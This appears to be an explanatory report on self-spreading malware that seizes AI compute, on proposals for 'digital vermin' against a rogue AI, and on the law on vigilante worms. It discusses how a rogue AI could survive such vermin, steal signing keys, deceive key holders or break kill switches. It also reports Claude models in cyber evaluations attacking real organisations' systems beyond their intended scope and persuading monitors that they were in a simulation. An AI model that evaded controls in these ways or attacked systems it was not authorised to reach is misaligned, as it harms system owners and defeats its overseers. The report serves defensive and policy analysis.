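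A count of exposed machines can greatly overstate how many are available at any one time. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,000 exposed hosts over 293 days running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware. A lasting core of 23,000, about 13 per cent, produced most of the observed activity. If exposed Ray servers come and go in the same way, a worm released on a given day would find far fewer than 230,000.

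*Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes PoeLLM, a later mining botnet that uses infected servers to look for more. Black Lotus Labs, which discovered it, found that it had infected more than 3,400 servers between April and October 2026. Such counts of actual infections are rare. Most of the servers ran AI services such as Ollama, but hundreds ran a PDF converter or a tool for software developers, and Markovic does not say how many had AI chips. Mirai reached far more devices on its first day.

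### Why the miners stopped at 60 per cent

ShadowRay 2.0 measured how much processing power a cluster had and claimed about 60 per cent of it. In the cluster with more than a thousand machines, 60 per cent was running at full capacity. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the limit was meant to keep owners from noticing, and Wiz, another security company, agrees that it avoided an obvious slowdown. The limit may have worked for a long time, because some evidence suggests that the operation began in September 2024, more than a year before Oligo found it.

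Operators of miners have good reason for such restraint, because a miner earns money only while its host is running, and an owner who notices the miner will remove it. Digital vermin would serve the opposite purpose, since they are supposed to make the host useless to the AI.

Suppose a rogue AI has a machine to itself until a miner takes 60 per cent of the processing power. The AI keeps 40 per cent, so each calculation takes two and a half times as long. It could make up the loss by occupying two and a half times as many machines, which would take about a day and eight hours if its copies doubled every day. Malware that behaved like ShadowRay 2.0 would slow a spreading AI briefly, and it would not stop one that only needed to survive.

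Vermin would not have to be so restrained. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw several hijacked clusters with their processors 99 per cent busy, so the miners' 60 per cent limit was a choice. But a machine with no spare capacity soon attracts its owner's attention. If the owner wiped the machine, that would remove the AI as well. If the owner found and deleted only the vermin, the AI would get all of its processing power back. This could happen if the AI kept its own use low, as the miners did, because it would then be harder to find than the vermin.

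### Miners that remove other miners

Several criminal groups got into the same Ray clusters and fought over them. ShadowRay 2.0 shut down other groups' miners, cut them off from the mining pools that paid them, and tried to keep those groups from returning. One program was denying compute to another on real AI hardware, which is the closest thing on record to what digital vermin are supposed to do. The clusters' owners gained nothing, because the winning group wanted the processing power for itself.

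Mining groups had been doing this for years. Sanmillan's *Technical Analysis* (2019) examines a miner used by Pacha Group, a criminal gang that attacked Linux servers and had begun targeting cloud infrastructure. The miner carried a list of programs to remove, including several that belonged to a rival, Rocke Group. It also blocked internet addresses, some of which Rocke had used. CERT-EU's *Hacking groups compete for cryptojacking cloud-based infrastructure* (2019) says the two groups were competing to compromise as much cloud infrastructure as they could. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Rocke's malware also killed and blocked other miners.

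None of these reports measures how often a removal succeeded, how long the winner kept the machine or which group ended up with more machines. They do show that criminals thought removal was worth the effort, and that an occupied machine was often still open to a second intruder. In the simulations by Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, the second worm did well only when it could enter machines that the first already held. Exposed clusters partly met that condition, although the latest intruder tried to keep others out.

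Removing a rival also depended on recognising it. Pacha's miner looked for particular file names, which works only until the rival changes them. ShadowRay 2.0 could also kill programs simply because they were using a lot of processing power. This would stop unfamiliar miners, but also the owner's work. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the competing groups often shut down legitimate workloads. Sanmillan warns that not all the addresses Pacha blocked were malicious, so some owners may have lost access to harmless services.

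Digital vermin would face the same choice between a narrow rule and a crude one. A rogue AI could evade a narrow rule by rewriting its software and a crude one by keeping its processor use low. Within two days in November 2025, the ShadowRay operators revised the rule their program used to tell its own miner from others, even though they were not facing a capable AI.

### Worms that have attacked AI infrastructure since

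After ShadowRay 2.0, another worm campaign targeted Ray, along with several other kinds of cloud software. A criminal group called TeamPCP began it in December 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group used infected machines to mine cryptocurrency, but also to store data, relay traffic and support theft and extortion.

In April 2026 SentinelLABS found a worm that started by deleting TeamPCP's tools from each machine it infected. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* reports that the worm also spread through exposed Ray clusters and told its operator whether it had replaced TeamPCP on each machine. As far as anyone knows, Welchia's author had no such record. The PCPJack operator presumably knows how often the removals worked, but has not published the result.

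The researchers first thought PCPJack might be the work of another researcher cleaning up TeamPCP's infections. They changed their minds when they found that the rest of the program stole passwords and keys. Their first guess was reasonable, because a vigilante worm could have started with the same steps. A computer's owner could just as easily mistake a government's worm for a criminal's.

PCPJack stole from the owners of the machines it infected, but it may also have given some of them their processing power back, because it deleted TeamPCP's miner and had none of its own.

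By July 2026 there was a third worm, CAI, which removed both of the others. *Захватить Kubernetes и выгнать соседей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how CAI attacks Ray and other cloud tools, steals passwords and mines cryptocurrency. The security company Hunt.io first saw CAI's infrastructure on 15 June, and within three weeks its operator had moved from testing to real attacks, though payments to the operator's cryptocurrency wallets confirmed only several successful infections. Three worms appeared in about seven months, but nobody has shown that any of them drove another out of a large number of machines.

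Criminals may also be losing interest in stealing computing power. Callahan's *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting* describes a botnet found in July 2026 that searches for exposed AI services to steal the keys to their owners' cloud accounts. A worm like this takes no noticeable processing power from anyone, at least until somebody uses the keys. But a key to a company's cloud account might give a thief control of far more machines than the one that leaked it.

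The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that in late October 2026, almost a year after Oligo's warning, an attacker was still using an exposed Ray cluster to install miners. The report does not describe this malware as self-spreading.

### How much AI compute such code could reach

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate is based on each chip's top speed and does not cover every owner, so the exact share is uncertain.

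A worm could reach some of the big five's 71 per cent as well as the other 29, because owners rent out much of what they have. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its compute between its own AI research, its other services and its cloud customers. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Many other users share the rest. Some of them rent machines from the largest companies and then leave their own software open to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that some of the exposed clusters were in commercial clouds, so some of ShadowRay's victims may well have been using the big five's hardware.

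The leading developers' own clusters are much harder to enter. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests of 25 smaller companies that rent out AI chips, some of which separated their customers from one another poorly. Leading developers also rent from companies like these, but they take whole machines that they share with nobody and require that no user or program be trusted by default. They generally let the rental company view their systems but not change them. ShadowRay 2.0 depended on owners leaving their clusters open to strangers, so it would not have got into these. Strong defences can still fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls, but getting past them takes more than an automatic search for unprotected clusters.

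The hardware differs as well. Google, the largest owner of AI computing power, relies mainly on chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI. A program written to use up Nvidia's chips would not automatically run on Google's, so vermin meant to occupy both would have to be built to run on both. A destructive program could avoid this problem by disabling the servers that hold the chips.

ShadowRay 2.0 is known to have seized only a small amount of compute by the standards of AI developers. Renting an A100 for a year at $3 to $4 an hour costs about $26,000 to $35,000. The largest cluster would have cost $3 million a year, enough to rent roughly 100 A100s, so most of its thousand-odd machines cannot have contained one. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips of a newer type. OWASP, a software security organisation, published an abstract for a conference talk on ShadowRay 2.0 that mentions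 "billions worth of compute". Even $1 billion a year would take more than 300 clusters as valuable as the largest one, and Lumelsky and Elbaz describe nothing on that scale.

A rogue AI might not need that scale, because running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A hundred A100s could be a useful refuge for an AI that had escaped from its developer. It would probably find the same exposed clusters that the miners found, and vermin could reach it there. Vermin would have much more trouble reaching an AI that used stolen money or stolen keys to rent machines from a cloud company, because it could configure those machines itself and would have no reason to leave them open.

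## How released code has been copied, taken over and changed

Once a worm is released, other people can copy it and release their own versions, or try to take control of the copies already running. The code might also change without anybody editing it. A safeguard against one of these risks may not protect against the others. For example, encrypting a worm's commands does not stop anyone from copying the worm.

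### Mirai's descendants

Mirai's creators ran a company that offered to protect servers for the game Minecraft from floods of traffic. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, they used the botnet to cause the floods they then offered to stop. On 30 September 2016 one of them published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked what happened over the next five months. They found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but there were clearly several operators. By mid-October two newer botnets had overtaken the original, judging by how often infected devices looked up their control servers through one large American internet provider. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, one of the newer botnets attacked Dyn, a company that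 helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

The copies also competed for devices. Mirai shut down competing malware, including other versions of Mirai, on the devices it infected. Some operators used their botnets to attack one another, and 47 of the 484 control-server addresses that Antonakakis and colleagues monitored were targets of Mirai attacks.

People did not need much skill to copy the code. Many changed only the list of factory passwords, and the botnet with the most lookups showed no sign of changes to its code. Another group developed its version rapidly, but its botnet ranked 19th out of 33 by lookups.

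Anyone who copies a worm's code can remove its built-in limits. Mirai's creators programmed it to avoid certain internet addresses, including some that belonged to the US Department of Defense. The operators of one of the largest variants deleted those addresses from the list. Someone who copied a vigilante worm could likewise delete an instruction to avoid hospitals.

Mirai's three creators later pleaded guilty to computer crimes, but this did not stop the copies. Trend Micro counts Mirai among three published programs that led to many later botnets. In early 2025, traffic from Mirai-based botnets was still the third most common type of attack in its class, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare, cited by Censys.

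Mirai's most powerful recent descendants are Aisuru, which appeared in 2024, and Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru that mainly infects Android TV boxes. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* reports an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times as large as Mirai's record-breaking 2016 attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website. It is uncertain how much of Mirai survives in Kimwolf. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* suggests that Kimwolf's makers first reused Aisuru's code, then redesigned the program because security products detected Aisuru too easily.

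In March 2026, the authorities dismantled the infrastructure of four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. Censys found that only 9 per cent of Aisuru's reported control servers remained active afterwards. Within four months, however, the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the operation. Volunteers submit these reports, so part of the increase may be due to more people looking.

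Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets, according to Nokia research cited by Censys. Over the same period, the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about one million to eight or nine million, though Censys does not say how many belonged to Kimwolf's successors. Nokia had already described five linked botnets whose operators shared tools and set up the botnets so that losing one would not affect the rest. If criminals adapted a government's worm in this way, the government could shut down every copy of its own version while the criminals' versions kept running.

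### Borrowed exploits and second versions

Sometimes people copy only the exploit, the part of a program that breaks in through a particular flaw. The Shadow Brokers published one of the NSA's exploits in April 2017. Four weeks later it helped WannaCry, a worm that encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world. NotPetya used the same exploit in June. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so two of America's adversaries had apparently reused an American tool within three months of its publication.

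The NSA lost this exploit without releasing a worm. Simulations of worm races suggest that an anti-worm would need to be ready in advance, so a government that wanted one would have to store it securely for years. If it were stolen without their knowledge, the owners of vulnerable machines could not prepare. Microsoft had published a patch a month before the NSA's exploit leaked, but the exploit still worked on every unpatched machine.

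Others can exploit the same flaw even if a worm's code doesn't leak. The Zotob worm began to spread on 14 August 2005, less than five days after Microsoft announced the flaw it used. According to Schneier's *The Zotob Worm*, at least a dozen other worms were using that flaw by 17 August, and some of Zotob's variants were taking infected machines from each other. Some of the dozen were unrelated to Zotob, so their writers may have worked from Microsoft's announcement.

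Defenders can also spread a method by explaining it. In January 2026 the security company Synthient disclosed how Kimwolf was reaching devices inside home networks. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices. A government's worm would raise the same problem, since the people whose machines it infected would have good reason to publish how it got in.

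Vigilante worms have left fewer descendants than Mirai. The White Team published the source code of its own worm, Wifatch (Schick, 2015), but nobody has described a criminal malware family based on it that is as large as Mirai's. Criminals may have had little use for Wifatch's code because Mirai, which appeared only a year later, was better suited to attacking websites.

Welchia returned in altered forms. A second version appeared in February 2004, weeks after the original's expiry date. It removed a different worm, MyDoom, and installed patches, but on Japanese-language web servers it replaced pages with a political message about Japan's wartime past. Nobody has established whether the original author wrote this version. Either way, an owner who considered the original benign could not safely have assumed the same about the second version.

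### Signed commands and the kill switch

A botnet is harder to take over if its copies accept only signed commands. The operator signs each command with a private key, and every copy of the worm carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. Someone who takes a copy apart can therefore see how it recognises its operator but cannot impersonate the operator.

Hajime seems to have begun requiring signatures only after its release. The version that Edwards and Profetis captured in October 2016 had a space for what might have been a signature, but the worm did not check it. A takeover was therefore probably easiest in the worm's first weeks, before its author required signatures and fixed the flaws that the two researchers had published.

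Requiring signed instructions can keep outsiders from taking control of infected devices. In late 2025 XLab took over one of the domain names that devices infected with Kimwolf used to find their control servers. On 4 December devices at about 1.83 million addresses contacted XLab's server. XLab could count them, but it presumably could not have ordered them to stop without the private key, because Kimwolf obeys only signed instructions.

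Kimwolf's operators soon switched to other names, and the number of addresses contacting XLab fell to around 200,000 a day. After further disruption by unknown parties, they began storing directions to their servers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can edit. In February 2026, Unit 42 found a version with another backup route, which the developers had added in response to the December disruptions. These measures kept the operators in control of the network. A government would need equally robust measures to stop its own worm while an opponent was attacking the network.

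Signing commands does not protect the computer that issues them, and an intruder with a working account on its control panel can send commands without forging anything. In January 2026 Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot suggesting that they had added their own account to the control panel of Badbox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million Android devices. Krebs on Security (2026) traced other accounts in the screenshot to people and companies connected with Badbox. A former associate said that this access would let the operators load Kimwolf directly onto Badbox's devices, though the screenshot does not prove that they did.

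WannaCry had a kill switch that anyone could use. Each new copy tried to contact a particular web address and shut down if it got an answer. On the first day of the outbreak, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address to study the worm, and this stopped most of its spread. Within days, other people had released versions with the check changed or removed.

Signatures weaken Vermeer's argument that a rogue AI might turn the vermin's kill switch against them, because the AI could not forge a signed command even after studying the vermin on thousands of machines. It could still try to steal the signing key or deceive the people who held it. Giving copies of the key to more officials would reduce the risk that an accident leaves nobody able to stop the vermin, but it would also give the AI more people to target.

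The AI might not need the command on machines it firmly controlled, since it could delete the vermin there directly. A stolen key would help it most on machines where it was losing to the vermin.

### Code that changes by itself

People made nearly all the known changes to the worms described so far. Some malicious programs change how their own code looks to avoid detection, but their programmers planned this, and what the programs do stays the same.

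Released code has also changed by accident. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a corrupted copy of their worm caused the crashes at Xerox PARC. In the 1990s Microsoft Word sometimes garbled viruses stored in documents, and a few of the damaged versions could still spread. But a random error usually makes a program fail, and there is no well-documented case of a worm becoming more dangerous through a copying mistake, so the fear that an ordinary worm will evolve out of control has little support.

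Digital vermin would differ from ordinary worms because they are supposed to modify themselves. No known vigilante worm did so, which means the historical record includes no test of the ability that Vermeer's vermin would depend on most.

Evolution would also endanger the kill switch. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten million vermin and one in a million has changed so that it ignores the stop command. The command leaves ten survivors. If they double every day, there will be ten million again in about 20 days, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9. All of them will descend from copies that ignored the command, so sending it again will probably achieve nothing. Any stop command spares the copies on which it does not work, and an expiry date would have the same weakness.

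The makers might try to put the kill switch in a part of the program that the vermin could not rewrite. This would be hard to guarantee on machines where a rogue AI could edit any part of the program. The AI would have no reason to repair a kill switch it had broken by accident, and it might want the switch broken if the vermin were doing more harm to people than to the AI.

### Letting an AI choose the targets

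An AI model could instead steer the program, choosing targets and adapting to resistance deliberately rather than by trial and error. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would work roughly this way. Several accidents in 2026 provide evidence about how well current models choose targets.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

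Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic revised that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

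In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later took the responses the model had received from the systems it was using and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the responses probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

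Anthropic also reran the incident from the point just before the model committed to the upload. When Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs, as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the model was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned.

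Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. It had identified the company as real, but treated it as a permitted target because the company's systems were reachable from the test network and the company had the same name as the fictional target. A worm steered by many copies of one model might likewise repeat a mistake everywhere, and having the copies check one another's choices might not help much.

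A hunter/killer AI would have to decide whether it had permission to attack and whether a machine was running the rogue AI. Nobody was trying to deceive the Claude models, but a rogue AI could plant false evidence. For instance, it could make a hospital's server look like one of its own hosts, or persuade the hunter that the operation was an exercise.

Clear instructions do help. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of trials. Three turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. The original test runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and a campaign against a rogue AI could last much longer. A government might have to keep repeating its instructions over a network that the AI was trying to disrupt. It might also be unable to name the permitted targets, because the hunter would have to find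 out which machines the AI had hijacked.

Another safeguard is a separate monitor that can block the model's actions. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents. But monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Vermeer suggested pairing a hunter with a second AI to restrain it, but the Mythos 5 result raises the possibility that the hunter would persuade the second AI to agree with it.

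Newer models make these mistakes less often. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly roughly 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but a hunter/killer AI would have that instruction.

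## The law on vigilante worms, and clean-ups run by the authorities

Anyone who released a vigilante worm today, even with good intentions, would probably commit a crime in the United States, Britain and most other countries with modern computer-crime laws. Since 2019, several governments have lawfully removed malicious programs from other people's computers without releasing worms.

### What the statutes forbid

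The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 and has amended many times. The version in the US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains three offences of damaging a computer, which differ mainly in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's state of mind.

| What the defendant did | Attitude to the damage | Longest usual prison term, first offence |
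|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sent a program or command that caused damage | Intended it | 10 years |
| Intentionally entered a computer without authorisation and caused damage | Was reckless about it | 5 years |
| Intentionally entered a computer without authorisation and caused damage and financial loss | Need not have foreseen it | 1 year |

The longer terms apply only if the offence did one of several kinds of harm, such as costing victims at least $5,000 in a year, threatening public health or damaging at least ten computers. Almost any successful worm would damage more than ten. If somebody who intended the damage also recklessly caused a death, the maximum sentence is life in prison.

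The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Digital vermin fit the first offence closely, because their purpose is to make processing power unavailable. Someone who wrote a patching worm could argue that closing a security hole improves a computer. That might defeat the first charge, but it would not help much with the other two if the worm crashed machines or choked a network, as Welchia did. Financial loss includes the cost of investigating an intrusion, so owners can incur a loss by checking whether a worm is benign.

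None of the three offences mentions motive. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, covers whether the defendant intentionally impaired a computer without authorisation, but not the defendant's reason. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. It has no such exemption for companies or volunteers, whom victims can also sue.

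Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is at least as strict. It is a crime to do something to a computer that you know is unauthorised if you intend to impair its operation or are reckless about doing so. The impairment can be temporary, and you need not have had a particular computer in mind, so it is no excuse that a worm selected its hosts automatically. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the act causes or seriously risks grave damage to, for example, a country's economy, and to life if the danger is to people's lives or health or to national security.

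The British Act also sets a prison term of up to two years for making a program for use in one of these offences, or for supplying one in the belief that somebody will probably use it that way. A person in Britain who posted an anti-worm's code, as HexXer did with Code Green, might therefore break the law without releasing the worm. An anti-worm would have to be ready before the outbreak, so a private group would take this risk just by preparing one.

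British security researchers have long complained that the Computer Misuse Act has no defence for people who act in good faith. One told The Record, a cybersecurity news service, that they had admitted to a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The government has since promised to reform the Act in the National Security Bill. In *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign asks for a defence that covers looking for vulnerabilities and studying attackers, which are both much milder acts than releasing a worm.

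The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, sets similar rules for about 80 countries. Its members must make it a crime to enter a computer, alter or delete data, or seriously hinder a system, when done intentionally and "without right". A member may limit the offence of entering a computer to people with a dishonest purpose, which could spare a well-meaning intruder. It may not limit the offence of altering data in this way, but it may require serious harm. A careful patching worm might therefore be legal in a country that used both options. Digital vermin probably would not be, because they are designed to hinder systems.

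Somebody who released a program against a rogue AI might instead plead necessity, arguing that they broke the law to prevent a greater evil. Courts usually require an imminent danger and no lawful alternative. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise this defence when a statute does not provide it. A jury might well sympathise with somebody who had stopped a catastrophe, but nobody could count on that beforehand. The defence would look much weaker if the program failed or the danger turned out to be imaginary.

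### What the Morris ruling decided

Robert Tappan Morris could claim a good purpose for his 1988 worm. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he released it to demonstrate that network security was inadequate and had tried to keep it from interfering with normal use.

The law then punished anyone who "intentionally" accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby prevented their authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both the access and the prevention of use, and that prosecutors therefore had to prove he had meant to stop people from using their machines. The judges held that it applied only to the access.

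Their main reason was a change in the wording. The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 Congress switched to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. The judges added that Congress had wanted to protect people who got into somebody else's files by accident, and that requiring intent for the access was enough to do this. A committee of the House of Representatives had described the offence as "malicious damage", which supported Morris, but the judges thought the wording and structure of the law outweighed such remarks.

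Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded the access he was allowed, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges replied that he had exploited holes in the network's programs instead of using those programs for their intended functions. They also agreed with the trial judge that the worm was designed to spread to computers where Morris had no account and no authority. This second point matters for every worm, because permission to run a program on one machine does not extend to the machines it copies itself to.

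Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The legal scholar Orin Kerr notes that another appeal court, in *United States v. Sablan* (1996), also refused to require proof of intended damage. Congress has since replaced the provision with the three offences in the table. The Morris rule remains most clearly in the third, where the only intent required is to break in. But prosecutors who want the ten-year maximum now have to prove that the defendant intended the damage.

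### Max Butler's patching worm

Unlike Morris's worm, Max Butler's made repairs, and he went to prison for releasing it. Butler was a security consultant in California who had also worked as an FBI informant. In 1998 many internet servers had a known hole in BIND, the software that translates website names into numerical addresses. Poulsen (2001), in *Eighteen months for 'White Hat' Hacker*, explains that a group of hackers had published a program that spread through this hole. Butler released his own strain, which broke into servers and then closed the hole. Within a few days it got into hundreds of computers belonging to the US military and its contractors.

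Vern Paxson, who later co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, was monitoring traffic at Berkeley Lab and the nearby university when he noticed unusual probing, followed by an attack on 13 university computers with a tool nobody had seen before (Berkeley Lab, 2000). The next day somebody used an Air Force computer to attack nine of the lab's machines, which the lab had to take offline. The intruder then e-mailed Paxson anonymously to say that he meant no damage and only wanted to show how vulnerable the internet was. Paxson's records helped federal investigators build their case.

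Prosecutors charged Butler with 15 offences. Reuters' *Ex-FBI Computer Informant Pleads Guilty to Hacking* (2000) reports that he admitted one of them, unauthorised access that recklessly caused damage. This is the middle offence in the table, and it does not require intent to harm anybody. In May 2001 Judge James Ware sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay $60,000 to the victims. Ware rejected the defence's argument that the Air Force and others had miscalculated their losses. He also said that people tempted to imitate Butler needed to know they could be locked up.

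Butler told the judge that he felt he was "in a race" to close the holes before malicious people could use them. But his worm also left a back door on every system it entered, which he did not explain in court. Poulsen (2001), in *Max Vision begins 18-month term*, quotes him from jail as saying that he had "good intentions overall" and had closed the hole in thousands of systems, probably tens of thousands, but nobody appears to have checked that number.

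In 2010 another judge sentenced Butler to 13 years for stealing credit card data. This does not prove what he wanted the back doors for in 1998, but it illustrates why an administrator cannot safely leave a friendly intruder's work in place. The people who wrote Welchia and Hajime have not been identified and, unlike Butler, have not faced a judge.

### PlugX, a worm without an owner

The clearest example of the authorities' clean-ups involves PlugX, a spying program that hackers linked to China have used since at least 2008. A version from 2020 copied itself to any USB drive plugged into an infected computer, and from the drive to the next computer. This let the worm reach computers with no internet connection, but also spread it around the world.

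The infected computers took orders from a server at a fixed internet address, which the operators eventually gave up. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, acquired the address for $7 and turned it into a sinkhole. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), a conference talk about the project, reports that more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole in six months, with between 90,000 and 100,000 doing so on any one day. As with Hajime, the daily figure is the better guide to the number of infected computers.

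Aimé and Meslay warned that "a dead botnet might not be truly dead". PlugX did not check that commands were signed, so anyone who bought the address for the same $7, including a criminal, could have controlled the computers.

Sekoia found that it could make the worm delete itself by sending a command that the worm's makers had built in, but this would leave any infected USB drive untouched. The company also developed a small program that would clean the drive as well if it was plugged in at the time. This second method meant running new code on a stranger's computer and rearranging the files on the drive. According to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*, Sekoia called it "highly intrusive" and warned of legal difficulties.

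The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024) reports that Sekoia let national response teams, police and cybersecurity authorities decide whether to use either method, because of the legal complications of wiping software from other people's systems. Sekoia could reach computers in 170 countries but had no authority over their owners. It built a portal where officials could see the infections in their own country, choose which networks to treat and start the removal.

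The Paris prosecutor's office began the operation on 18 July 2024 with help from Europol, the European Union's police agency. About 100 victims in six countries had benefited by the time the operation was announced. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that, by the end, 34 countries had asked for data on their infections, 22 had shown interest in removing them, and ten had gone ahead. The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses.

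That is nearly 11 messages per address. Several infected computers can share an address, and a computer can catch the worm again from its owner's USB drive, so the number of messages does not show how many computers were cleaned for good. The number of addresses is about 6 per cent of the number the sinkhole recorded in a single day. Sekoia was not surprised, because the countries that took part were not the most heavily infected, and some had selected only certain networks.

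### The American warrants

The FBI joined the operation in August 2024. The legal basis was a rule of federal criminal procedure that lets one judge authorise remote searches of illegally damaged computers if they are in at least five districts. An FBI agent set out the plan in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, dated December 2024.

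The FBI waited for infected computers to contact the server, which French police now controlled, rather than searching for them. It had the server request each computer's internet address and, if the address was American, send the command to self-delete. The agent swore that the FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions or send back the files' contents. The application did not include a request to collect anything else from the computers.

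Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to keep returning to the court, and it obtained nine in all. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The FBI cleaned about a tenth as many computers, but its share of the infected computers may have been larger, because one computer may have used many addresses over 15 months and some owners may have removed the worm themselves. In December, after almost four months of removals, the agent believed that numerous computers were still infected.

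### What stayed out of reach

Some of the remaining infections could not receive a command from any server, because PlugX was built to get into computers that never connect to the internet. The self-delete command also did not clean infected USB drives, which can restart the spread when somebody plugs them in years later. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spread made it "nearly unstoppable". They also knew of three other control servers, and taking over one server did not give Sekoia control of computers that reported to the others.

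Other infections remained because nobody with authority over them acted. Germany received Sekoia's data, but its federal police told heise online that they could not use the French method, mainly because they lacked emergency powers in this area. Germany's cybersecurity agency passed the data to internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers. The agency knew from experience that few people clean their computers after such a warning. By January 2025 it considered the number of German infections very low and evidently had more urgent problems.

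A worm would not have needed Germany's permission, which is the main attraction of releasing one. It would still have missed the disconnected computers and the drives in drawers unless it also spread by USB drive, and then its makers could not have recalled it from those places.

### Retadup, Emotet and the common pattern

French police had already tried this approach in 2019 on Retadup, a worm that mined cryptocurrency on Windows computers, most of them in Latin America. The antivirus company Avast found a flaw in how the worm communicated with its control server, and most of the control infrastructure was in France. With a prosecutor's approval, the gendarmerie replaced the server with one that made the worm destroy itself on any infected computer that connected. Avast counted more than 850,000 removals, far more than the ten countries in the PlugX clean-up achieved together.

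Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malware, needed a heavier intervention. Police from several countries seized its servers in January 2021. German police then used the servers to send infected computers a replacement program, which cut them off from the criminals and uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. This was the police's own software rather than a command already in the malware, and heise online reports that many experts considered the operation legally borderline at best. Most people now regard it as a success, although criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November 2021.

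In each case the authorities used a command channel that the malware's makers had created. They acted with the approval of a court or prosecutor, used a removal step that they could test beforehand, and sent out nothing that copied itself. The infected computers made the first contact, so the clean-ups produced none of the search traffic that made Welchia so disruptive. A faulty command could have harmed only computers that were already infected. Police could also stop the whole operation by switching off one server, as Silex's author did. American officials have used court orders against other botnets too. In January 2024 they neutralised one made up of hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence controlled.

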